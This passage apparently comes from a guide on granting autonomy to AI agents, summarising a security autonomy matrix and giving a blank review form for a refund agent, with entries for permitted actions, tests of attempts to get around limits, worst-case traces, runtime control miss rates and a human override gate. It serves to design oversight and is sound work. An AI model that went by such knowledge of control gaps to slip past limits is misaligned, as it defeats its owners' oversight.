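*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) applies similar discipline to agents that do security work. In a summary for the training company SANS, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes that an agent earns autonomy through its record and can lose it, that every grant expires, and that a significant change of model reopens the decision. He adds that an owner can often give an agent more autonomy by making its actions reversible. For example, an agent can quarantine phishing emails instead of deleting them. This makes the worst trace less harmful, so the owner needs less of a track record before granting autonomy.

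### A record for the reviewer

The one-page form below covers one harm, so the refund agent needs two copies. The entries for the accountable person, human gate, remaining risk and expiry date come from Zeltser's matrix. The line for the type of argument follows Lee and colleagues' distinction between claims about a system's controls and claims about the model's own behavior.

| Entry | To fill in |
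|---|---|
| Agent and setting | ____ , used for ____ at ____ |
| Configuration | Model version ____ ; surrounding software ____ ; permissions as of ____ |
| Claim | Harm from ____ stays below ____ per ____ |
| Who chose that figure, and why | ____ |
| Permitted actions | Each tool ____ ; the account it runs under ____ ; what the agent chooses ____ |
| Enforcement tests | Attempts to get around the limits ____ ; date ____ ; result ____ |
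| Worst permitted trace | Actions ____ ; how many ____ ; when ____ ; with what content ____ ; in what combination ____ |
| Harm from that trace | ____ × ____ = ____ , or no bound found |
| Type of argument | Static limits / runtime controls / evidence about the model |
| Verdict on static limits alone | Complete / incomplete |
| Runtime controls needed | Control ____ ; miss rate ____ ; delay ____ ; parts shared with other controls ____ |
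| Track record needed | ____ failures in ____ runs; reviewed or unreviewed ____ ; attacks included ____ |
| Work lost to the limits | Tasks ____ ; cost per year ____ |
| Human gate | ____ can approve, override or undo an action within ____ |
| Remaining risk | ____ |
| Changes that would reverse the verdict | ____ |
| Accountable person | ____ |
| Expires on | ____ , or on any change to the configuration |
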